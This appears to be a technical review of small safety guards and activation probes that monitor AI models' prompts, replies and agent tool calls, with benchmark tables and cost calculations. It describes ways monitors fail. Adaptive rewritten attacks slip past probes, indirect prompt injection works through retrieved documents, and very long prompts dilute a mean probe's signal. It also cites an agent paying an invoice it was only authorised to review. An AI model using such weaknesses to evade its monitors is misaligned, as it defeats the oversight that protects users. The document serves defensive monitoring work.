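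Qwen also measured how promptly the guard flags a reply. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. An early flag cuts off a harmless reply, while a late one may come after the user has read or copied the harmful part. Even a flag in the right sentence can come after the harmful words. An operator can reduce the risk of showing harmful text by displaying the reply a sentence or two behind the guard, which adds a short delay at the start.

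### Policies in the training data and policies in the prompt

The security course needs a guard whose rules the operator can change, but most guards learn fixed rules during training. OpenAI points out that a conventional classifier never receives the written policy. It learns from thousands of labelled examples and infers the rules from what the unsafe ones have in common. When a rule changes, the developer has to correct the labels that are now wrong and retrain the classifier. With a distilled guard, the developer also needs a teacher that can apply the new rule.

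Retraining can be frequent. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. From traffic between April and June, the researchers selected six threats the guard was missing and trained a new version for each. Three were new jailbreak techniques. The other three were kinds of content the guard had not learned to flag, such as help with gambling.

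Operators can adjust some guards in limited ways without retraining them. The student models that da Cruz Filho and colleagues built give a separate score for each of seven categories, so an operator can raise the threshold for sexual content without changing the one for self-harm. Qwen3Guard labels some cases "controversial" and lets the operator decide whether to treat them as safe or unsafe. To create the label, Qwen trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marked the cases on which the models disagreed.

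This choice can matter more than the size of the guard. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 82.8% on ToxicChat and 76.3% on Aegis, a stricter test set, when controversial prompts count as safe. When they count as unsafe, its F1 is 69.5% on ToxicChat and 90.8% on Aegis. Neither adjustment can add a new rule, such as one against discussing cheats on a video game forum.

gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a new rule because it reads the policy each time it runs. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving its verdict. To change a rule, the operator edits the text.

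OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares both sizes with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal version, and with general models given the same task:

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
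| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column look low because OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got all of them right. A model with an independent 85% chance of being right on each of five policies would score only 44%. The safeguard models are the same size as the gpt-oss models they were trained from, so their lead of 11 to 14 points shows the effect of the extra training. A sixfold increase in size adds less than 3 points.

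OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard and may be preferable for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. The model's written reasoning helps a developer see how it applied a policy. But the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict follows the operator's rules.

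Mistral AI's Shieldstral also reads its policy when it runs but writes no reasoning. The operator phrases the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the guard returns a score in a single step. Checking ten rules separately takes ten runs, although one broad question can cover several rules.

Calvi and colleagues tested Shieldstral on policies that differed from those in its training data. Each test question came with one text that broke the policy and another that broke only a similar one, so the guard could not succeed just by recognising harmful content. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is much larger and slower. The test may favour Shieldstral somewhat, because its makers used much the same method to generate the test pairs and part of the training data, though with different models and categories.

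Most of the difference came from the training data. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations on a validation set of this kind, with an F1 of 61.1%. Adding generated pairs of similar harms raised its F1 to 84.4%. Averaging this version's parameters with those of two others raised it to 88.7%.

A guard whose prompt includes a policy may not be able to follow a different one. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt always contains a written policy, but Oblakov and colleagues warn that changing that policy requires new testing and possibly further training.

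### Compact guards in late 2026

Many recent guards have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, but only some are distilled. The table includes the two student models from da Cruz Filho and colleagues for comparison.

| Guard | Parameters | What it checks | Where its training labels came from | Distilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Messages, and replies with their conversation | Larger Qwen models and some human annotators | Yes |
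| Students of Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 million or 0.5 billion | Messages | Llama Guard 3 8B, with corrections | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Messages, replies, message and reply together, images | Public datasets and synthetic examples | No |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | The last message or reply | Existing datasets and synthetic examples | No |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | Messages, replies, conversations, tool calls | Human annotators and synthetic examples, for the previous version | No known teacher |

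Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples. Several larger Qwen models voted on the labels, and their combined verdicts had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. Qwen then used a 32-billion-parameter model to correct remaining errors, which added about 0.5 to 1.1 points of F1. Qwen calls only this last step distillation, but the guard would be distilled even without it, because the labels it learned from already came from larger models.

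On English prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 88.1%, close to the largest model's 90.0%. The gap is wider on prompts in 40 languages, where the smallest scores 74.8% and the largest 85.0%. The English averages are inflated because Qwen used whichever treatment of controversial cases scored better on each test set. With the same treatment on every test set, the averages fall to about 85% and 86%. PolyGuard, an older guard with 7 billion parameters, scores 87.0% on the same tests without a setting chosen for each one.

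Shieldstral's training set is much larger, at 54.1 million examples, including 4.4 million synthetic texts and 4.5 million examples with images. A language model filtered out examples whose labels differed from its own, but it did not supply the labels that remained. Shieldstral's connection to distillation comes from its base model. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that Mistral pruned the larger Mistral Small 3.1 in stages and used it as the teacher for the smaller models. Shieldstral therefore inherited general language ability through distillation, while its safety training was separate. Its average F1 on text is 84.9%, matching gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On images it scores 83.8%, ahead of the next-best guard at 77.6%. According to Mistral AI, it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

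Granite Guardian can check an assistant's tool calls for errors and judge whether a reply agrees with the documents the assistant looked up. IBM built version 4.1, which replaces version 3.3, on its Granite 4.1 language model with 8 billion parameters. In results published by Ollama, which distributes models for local use, the new version is slightly worse on general safety, with an F1 of 0.79 instead of 0.81, but much better at judging text against several written requirements. Its balanced accuracy on that task rose from 0.458 to 0.844, where guessing would give 0.5. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for moderate workloads such as spot checks, and offers a model with 38 million parameters for detecting hate, abuse and profanity where speed matters more. IBM trained and tested version 3.3 only in English, according to its documentation.

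HiveTraceGuard-Pro, released in September 2026, is a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned without distillation. Its 464,092 training examples are in Russian and English, and most of their labels come from existing datasets. The team also generated some text by asking a language model for either a harmful or a harmless message, and labeled each message according to what it had requested.

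Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards through the same tests, so their results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The table shows F1 scores on English prompts and replies from Aegis 2.0 and on unaltered Russian requests, along with the median time per check.

| Guard | English prompts | English replies | Russian requests | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6 billion) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 14 |
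| Shieldstral (3 billion) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 15 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 17 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 72 |
| SingGuard (2 billion) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 53 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 37 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 153 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 63 |

In English, guards with 0.6 billion parameters score within 0.02 of much larger ones from the same family. In Russian, the smallest Qwen3Guard scores well below the largest, which fits Qwen's own results in other languages. The gap between the two YuFeng-XGuard models is smaller. *TRACE* lists 2.8 million training examples for both, and both can explain their verdicts and accept new categories of harm. All the newer guards in the table score higher than Llama Guard 3, the teacher in several of the distillation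 experiments, so a developer starting today could choose a better teacher.

Oblakov and colleagues made one of the guards they tested, and their results favour it in places. They wrote the Russian test and used it during development. They also found that 21% of the English prompts overlapped with their guard's training data, although removing exact copies barely changed its score. Across all the tests, the guard wrongly flagged 27% of harmless cases and missed 16% of harmful ones. Its speed also depends on the server settings; the same model took 33 milliseconds with different ones.

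Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.30 on ToxicChat in this study, 0.49 in the HarmAug paper and 0.54 in Qwen's report. These differences probably come from the version of the test set and how each team ran the guard, and they are larger than most of the differences between guards.

The newest of these small guards is the 0.6-billion-parameter model in *UniGuard*, from October 2026. *UniGuard* compares it with general guards on prompts and replies, and with specialised guards on records of agents' actions and on written policies. If one small guard handled all of these well, an operator would not need to run several.

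### What happens after a flag

The guard only classifies text, and the operator decides how the software responds. The simplest response is to refuse. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a system with a milder option, in which the assistant still answers but receives extra instructions that steer it towards safe, educational content. The system assigns a response to each category of harm and applies the stricter one if a message falls into two categories. A message flagged as both misinformation and hate speech is therefore refused, although one flagged only as misinformation would get a steered answer.

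The software can also delay a message until a slower guard has checked it, as OpenAI does for some subjects. In other cases, OpenAI lets the conversation continue while its slower model checks it in the background, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. This keeps the assistant fast, but the user may see harmful text before the check finishes. If a guard flags a reply partway through, the software can go back to an earlier point and have the assistant continue differently. This works best if the user has not yet seen the removed text.

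Logging a flag does not interrupt the user, so it suits a guard that makes many false positives. An operator can use the logged flags to see which rules cause trouble and as examples for retraining. Human review gives better verdicts on difficult cases but is expensive. In the earlier million-message example, reviewing the roughly 39,000 flags at two minutes each would take 1,300 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless messages. An operator would have to set a much stricter threshold or send only the most serious categories to reviewers.

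The operator also has to decide what happens when the guard stops working. Oblakov and colleagues distinguish a "fail-open" system, which lets all messages through during an outage, from a "fail-closed" one, which blocks them all. Failing open may be acceptable for a profanity filter, but it is much riskier where the guard is the main protection against serious harm.

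## Monitors inside the system: activations, reasoning and tool calls

Guards inside the system are either probes, which work within the neural network, or text guards, which work between an agent's steps. A probe takes almost no compute to run but is tied to one model. Text guards can work with any agent, but they have to judge actions that often look harmless by themselves.

### How a linear probe works

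While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes several thousand activations for every token. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes such a list of activations, x, and computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b is −0.2, then the total is 0.6 and the score is about 0.65.

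The probe needs very little computation because the monitored model has already computed x to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model with 27 billion parameters, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. Only an operator who can read the activations can use a probe, so a company that uses another firm's assistant over the internet usually can't add its own.

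### Training a probe to follow a reply

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its soft labels came from a large guard that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same model. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token so that the software can stop a harmful reply partway. The team therefore changed the usual training in two ways.

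The team averaged the probe's raw scores, the values of w · x + b, over 16 consecutive tokens. A single token can get a high score for no good reason, and without averaging, that would be enough to block a reply. With averaging, only a run of suspicious tokens can block it. In use, the team replaced this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then needs to store only one number.

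They also changed the loss, because a label for the whole exchange is misleading for parts of it. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to a dangerous recipe. One has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. The team's loss gives each position t in the exchange its own weight:

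loss = Σ weight(t) · BCE(label, σ(z(t))), where weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the averaged raw score at position t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. If the averaged scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, provided that the probe gives a high score once the harmful part arrives. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the loss comes from the most confident false alarm. This suits a guard that checks replies as they are generated, since a single flag blocks everything that follows.

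The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's systems, using the same 0.1% refusal threshold as for its text guards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small text guard and almost as well as one three times that guard's size. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting or reading fewer layers each made it worse. The probe's main weakness was flagging harmless scientific requests more often than the text guards did.

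Combining the probe with the larger text guard worked better than combining the two text guards. The probe's scores matched the text guards' scores less closely, so the probe was more likely to catch what they missed. Anthropic's full production system uses the same combination, with the probe checking everything first.

### What a probe takes from the assistant

In ordinary distillation, the student has to learn both to extract features from a text and to use them to classify it. A probe only has to learn the classification, because the assistant's layers have already extracted the features. Training on the teacher's labels sets the probe's weights w, which determine how much each activation counts as a sign of harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the teacher started as a copy of the assistant, so many of the features it used were probably already present in the activations x.

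Calling a probe a small model is therefore a little misleading, because it has few parameters of its own but depends on a very large network. This lets it recognise things that a separate guard with equally few parameters could not. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations it reads, so if that sum can't recover a distinction, better labels won't help. The labels still determine what the probe classifies as harmful, so it can reproduce its teacher's mistakes like any other student model.

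An earlier comparison at Anthropic gives some idea of how much the large network contributes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several monitors on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. Some monitors were separate models of different sizes, while others reused a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The table's compute figures for the monitors that reuse the large model are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps that model's details confidential.

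| Monitor | Cost, relative to the large model | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate model, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| Large model with only its last layer retrained | 4% | About the same as a separate model that costs 25% |

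Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. Compared with separate models that did equally well on the test, the retrained models also had a higher loss on examples like those in training. The team's explanation is that a monitor built on a larger network handles unfamiliar prompts better. The size of the network that read the text did matter in this experiment, and a monitor can reuse the assistant's network with almost no extra compute.

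When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the running-average probe or the retrained layer to screen prompts for a much larger guard, they cut the compute needed by more than 90% with no significant loss of accuracy. However, nobody had attacked these monitors directly, as the jailbreaks in the test came from people who were trying to beat other guards and didn't know about the new ones. Probes could do worse under direct attack, in part because they read the activations of the model that the attacker is already manipulating.

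### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Probes can also flag conversations that need care even though the user has broken no rule. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. It makes sense to examine a flagged conversation more closely rather than refuse the request.

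The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated how much was at stake in each. The team discarded examples with middling ratings and those in which single words revealed the answer. The tests used six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests that involve tools.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters scored about the same but needed roughly a million times as much computing. But with thresholds set to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones,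 and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should act alone where a false positive would directly affect the user.

GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so these scores partly measure how closely the probes match GPT-4o's labels. The team acknowledges that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

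Single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the team removed the word "emergency". The probe had also learned from its synthetic training data to associate mild words such as "minor" with low stakes, which sometimes lowered its score for a serious case. A larger student trained on the same examples might make this second error too.

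McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe will be used improved it significantly. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. The researchers did not give their fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so those monitors might have improved too.

They also tried sending the cases with middling probe scores to a text monitor and averaging the two scores. With this method, a fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters could do as well reading 40% of the cases as reading all of them.

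### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes under conditions closer to a working product's. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work.

The Google DeepMind team trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and made every test set differ from the training data. Ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The ordinary test traffic consisted entirely of coding requests, which were absent from the validation traffic. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by a language model appeared only in the tests. The team chose each probe's threshold using the validation data rather than the test data.

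The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and the harmful ones had an attack request before, after or among the files. Probes trained on short prompts often missed these requests. A mean probe averages its raw scores over all tokens. If the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 450 other tokens score −0.5 each, the average is just above zero and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −0.5 and the probe misses the request.

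An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights always add up to 1, so a huge number of irrelevant tokens can still take most of the weight. The team therefore designed MultiMax, which scores each token in several ways and adds up only the highest score from each. Length no longer dilutes the signal, but a very long text contains many more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. As a compromise, the rolling-mean design takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, much as Anthropic's probe requires a run of suspicious tokens.

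The table shows how often each monitor made a mistake. The last column averages the errors over all nine test sets and counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
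| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better than the rolling-mean design, but training took 22 times as much compute. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a form of MultiMax by itself. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%. These designs help mainly when a probe is used on longer texts than it was trained on. On 12 public datasets without this difference in length, the ordinary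 attention probe did about as well as any other.

The rolling-mean probe performs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when they are prompted to do the same job, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. The paper's text describes another of its probes as better than all the language models, but in its results Flash and Pro both have slightly lower errors than that probe. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could change in another test.

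Combining a probe with a language model, Flash, gave the lowest error. The probe classified prompts on its own when its score was very low or very high, and passed the rest to Flash. Flash processed fewer than a tenth of the prompts, and the system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more prompts eventually made the results worse. The reduction in errors is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and the team chose the best operating point using the test results.

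None of these designs did much to stop an attacker who adapts to the monitor. Among rewritten attacks that still drew a harmful reply, the rolling-mean probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed about a fifth. The team writes that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate" of adaptive attacks. Google has put probes into Gemini anyway because they add a layer of protection at very little cost.

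### What a guard reads between an agent's steps

An agent may discuss a dangerous request in some detail in its written reasoning before refusing it, so a guard trained on finished replies could flag reasoning that led to a safe decision. An unsafe action can also follow reasoning that looks safe, which is a reason to check the action as well.

A tool call usually contains only the name of a tool and a few values. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user authorised it only to review the invoice. The payment goes to the right company for the right amount, so a guard can't recognise the mistake unless it also reads the user's request.

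Attackers can plant instructions in documents that an agent retrieves, a threat known as indirect prompt injection. The guard needs to know where an instruction came from, because "Send the customer list to this address" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page. The source is less obvious when the message comes from another agent, which may be passing on the user's wishes or something it read in a document.

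Training on chat mostly teaches a guard to recognise harmful content, and the invoice and the customer list contain none. Jiao and Anderson tested this with pairs of agent records. The two records in each pair had identical messages and final actions, but the unsafe one left out information from the description of the tool the agent called. Three open guards did no better than chance at giving the unsafe record the higher score. The same guards correctly ranked more than 70% of the pairs in which one record contained openly harmful content.

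The researchers then built a linear probe at each layer of the guards, using the average difference in activations between the unsafe and safe versions as its weights. The best probe ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. To check that it wasn't reacting to just any shortened description, they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, and the probe's accuracy fell to near chance. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

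So these guards were large enough to represent the difference between the two records, but their training had not taught them to use it in their verdicts. The experiment did not test much smaller guards, which might not represent the difference. The weights for unsafe tool use had almost nothing in common with those for harmful content, so more chat data would probably do little to help a guard judge tool calls.

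### Reading another agent's record with a probe

Jiao and Anderson built a guard called TACIT on this finding. It feeds the agent's whole record into a separate language model, Qwen3-4B, and applies a probe to that model's activations. Because TACIT doesn't need the agent's own activations, it can monitor agents whose internals the operator can't access. However, it loses the main computational saving of an ordinary probe, because a model with 4 billion parameters has to process the record. It still takes only 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard of the same size, because it doesn't generate a written verdict.

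On six benchmarks of agent records, the linear probe had an average macro-F1 of 80.7%. AgentDoG, a guard of the same size made for agents, scored 62.3%, and Qwen3Guard scored 38.4%. A version of the probe that combines several layers reached 86.2%. But TACIT had trained on other examples from these benchmarks. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the linear probe fell to 62.6% and the multi-layer version to 65.7%, while AgentDoG scored 61.1%. Most of TACIT's lead therefore came from training on examples from the benchmarks. Its training labels also came from the benchmarks, so TACIT is not a distilled guard.

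Researchers have also used probes to find ordinary faults in agents. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that linear probes on the middle layers can detect errors in tool calls, including types of error absent from training. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that needed one, and a probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions before the agent moved on. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a probe that detects declining reasoning quality. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 in its best small study, but its performance varied by type of task. These probes address reliability more than safety, but they suggest that activations contain useful information about what an agent is about to do.

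### UniGuard

*UniGuard* tries to fix the training data rather than read the activations. It takes 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and uses a language model to rewrite each in several forms: a longer conversation, a record of an agent using tools and a record of several agents working together. It then fine-tunes the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model on these versions and the original prompts or replies, so that the guard sees the same harm in different settings.

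The training loss has three parts. An ordinary classification loss rewards the correct label. A contrastive loss makes the guard's internal representations more alike for versions of the same case that share a label, and pushes different cases apart. A calibration loss adjusts the guard's confidence. If the guard gives its verdict on an agent record 95% confidence but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% in the other versions of the case, this loss lowers its confidence. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because an operator can send a low-confidence verdict to a better judge but will probably act on a high-confidence one.

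The table shows F1 on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in this training. ATBench contains long agent records, and the other two test whether behaviour breaks a written policy.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | 8.3% | 8.0% | 70.4% |
| UniGuard (0.6 billion) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
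| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard (4 billion) | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

AgentDoG and PolicyGuard each score highest on the benchmark closest to their training, but PolicyGuard fails almost completely on agent records. UniGuard does reasonably well on all three benchmarks and comes close to two older general models. The larger Qwen3Guard is no better than the smaller one on agent records, so the original guard's low score there came mainly from its training data. UniGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points on average.

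Most of the improvement seems to come from the new examples. Without the contrastive and calibration losses, average F1 still rose from 23.6% to 55.7%, which is about 70% of the gain from the full method, which reached 68.7%.

The calibration loss hardly changes F1 but makes the guard's confidence much more accurate. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right, was 43 points for the original guard, 30 for UniGuard without the calibration loss and 8 with it. An operator could let the calibrated UniGuard decide 73% to 78% of cases on its own, compared with 34% to 42% without calibration, although the uncalibrated guard was more accurate on the fewer cases it decided.

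UniGuard inherits its distillation from Qwen3Guard, which learned its labels from larger models. UniGuard's new training relies mainly on existing labels and synthetic text. Its developers warn that synthetic records may be simpler than real ones, and they don't claim that the guard can handle new tools or new kinds of harm. Its F1 of 66% on agent records also means it would make many errors if used alone.

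### Other compact guards for agents

Several other groups released small agent guards in 2026, and most of them also started with better training records. *BraveGuard* (2026) fine-tuned existing 4- and 8-billion-parameter guards on the records of OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a recall of 95.2% and an F1 of 86.1%, which implies a precision of about 79%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

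*MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard small enough to run on a phone, where an agent taps through apps on the user's behalf. Its developers generate training records automatically. One model proposes an attack, an agent carries out the task in a simulated app, and the software records the effect of every action. A record counts as unsafe only if a checker finds that an effect went beyond what the user had authorised. The developers pair each unsafe record with a harmless one. In some pairs, the harmless record shows the same operation performed with the user's permission, so the guard has to learn about authorisation because it can't tell the two apart by the action alone.

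*EMBGuard* (2026) offers guards with 2 and 4 billion parameters for robots and other agents that act in physical space. Before each action, the guard receives the proposed action and a camera image, and names the hazard and the type of risk. The agent can use this warning to choose a safer action, so a guard that detects danger but names the wrong hazard could lead the agent to the wrong remedy.

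All these guards check for actions an agent should not take. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also cause harm by failing to do something it should. For example, an agent that finds a leaked password while repairing a server and tells nobody has taken no forbidden action. To catch this, a guard would have to identify what the agent was obliged to do and detect that it hadn't done it in time.

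### False alarms, rare attacks and new tools

A guard may check an agent many times during one task, and each check can raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how the risk grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten checks (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% over twenty. Checks on the same task are often similar, which can lower these figures, but an operator who sets the threshold for single checks will still tend to interrupt more tasks than intended.

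Gao also used probes to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, a deliberately severe test. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases, those in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 19% to 20%. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and treats the evidence as insufficient.

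Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to set a threshold that will, with 95% confidence, cause false alarms in no more than 5% of tasks. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the highest-scoring 5% of harmless tasks, in which case even the highest score in the sample would be too low a threshold. Each task counts only once, however many checks it includes. In a second agent benchmark, Gao had only 23 such tasks, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate.

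Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in tests. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then trained simple detectors on records of tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

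The detectors that had performed best became the worst when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test involved tools from the training data. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this, because the detectors learned not to rely on the names.

A change of benchmark was harder for the detectors, and none trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. Yet one design reached an AUROC of 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. The detectors had probably learned superficial features, such as attack phrases that one benchmark repeats. AlignmentCheck, which uses a general language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second. However, it ran a 70-billion-parameter model at every step, and at an attack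 rate of 2%, about nine in ten of its alerts would still be false.

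## Passing doubtful cases from a small guard to a larger one

A guard that blocks everything it flags needs a strict threshold to avoid blocking harmless cases, so it misses more harmful ones. A cascade eases this trade-off by having a larger guard check what the small one flags before the software refuses anything.

A false positive in the first stage then uses some extra computing and perhaps adds a short delay. The operator can therefore set the first threshold loosely enough to flag 5% or 10% of all traffic, a rate that would ruin the product if every flag meant a refusal. Even a fairly weak model can catch most harmful cases if it is allowed that many false positives.

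The larger guard can't correct the small one's misses because it receives only the cases the small one flags. A harmful exchange that scores below the small guard's threshold goes through without a second check. If the small guard catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the cascade can't catch more than 95%, no matter how good the larger guard is.

### What a cascade catches and what it costs

Two formulas describe a simple cascade:

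recall = R₁ × R₂

cost per exchange = c₁ + e · c₂

R₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and R₂ is the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. The first stage uses c₁ of compute per exchange and the second uses c₂. The share of all traffic that the first stage escalates is e.

Suppose a system handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage catches 95% of the harmful ones and escalates 5.5% of all traffic. The second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

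| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 54,905 |
| Flagged by the second stage | about 86 | about 275 |

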